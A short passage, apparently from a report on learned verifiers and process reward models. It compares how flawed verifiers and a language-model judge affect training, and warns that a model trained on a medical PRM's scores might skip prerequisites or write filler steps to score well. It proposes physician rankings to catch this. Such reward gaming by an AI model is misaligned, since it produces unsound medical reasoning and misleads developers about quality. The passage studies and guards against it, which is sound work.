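A language model used as the judge did no measurable harm. The model trained on its scores ended at 0.865, about level with the exact measure. After these training runs, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and the judge did so only 9% of the time. The result comes from one run with one judge. The flawed verifier also did harm in all ten repeat runs on a second implementation, but the harm was much smaller, and in three runs it was within the range of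 chance.

A medical PRM's likely weak points are the errors it already misses. The PRM trained on MedPRMBench catches only about half of missing prerequisites, so a model trained on its scores might learn to skip prerequisites. Its training data also labelled filler steps as correct, so the model could learn to write more of them. Nobody has yet shown that either would happen. Before using the PRM as a reward, developers could ask physicians to rank pairs of chains from the model they intend to train, and count how often the PRM gives the worse chain a higher score. They would need to repeat the count during training, because the model's reasoning will change as it learns which steps score well.
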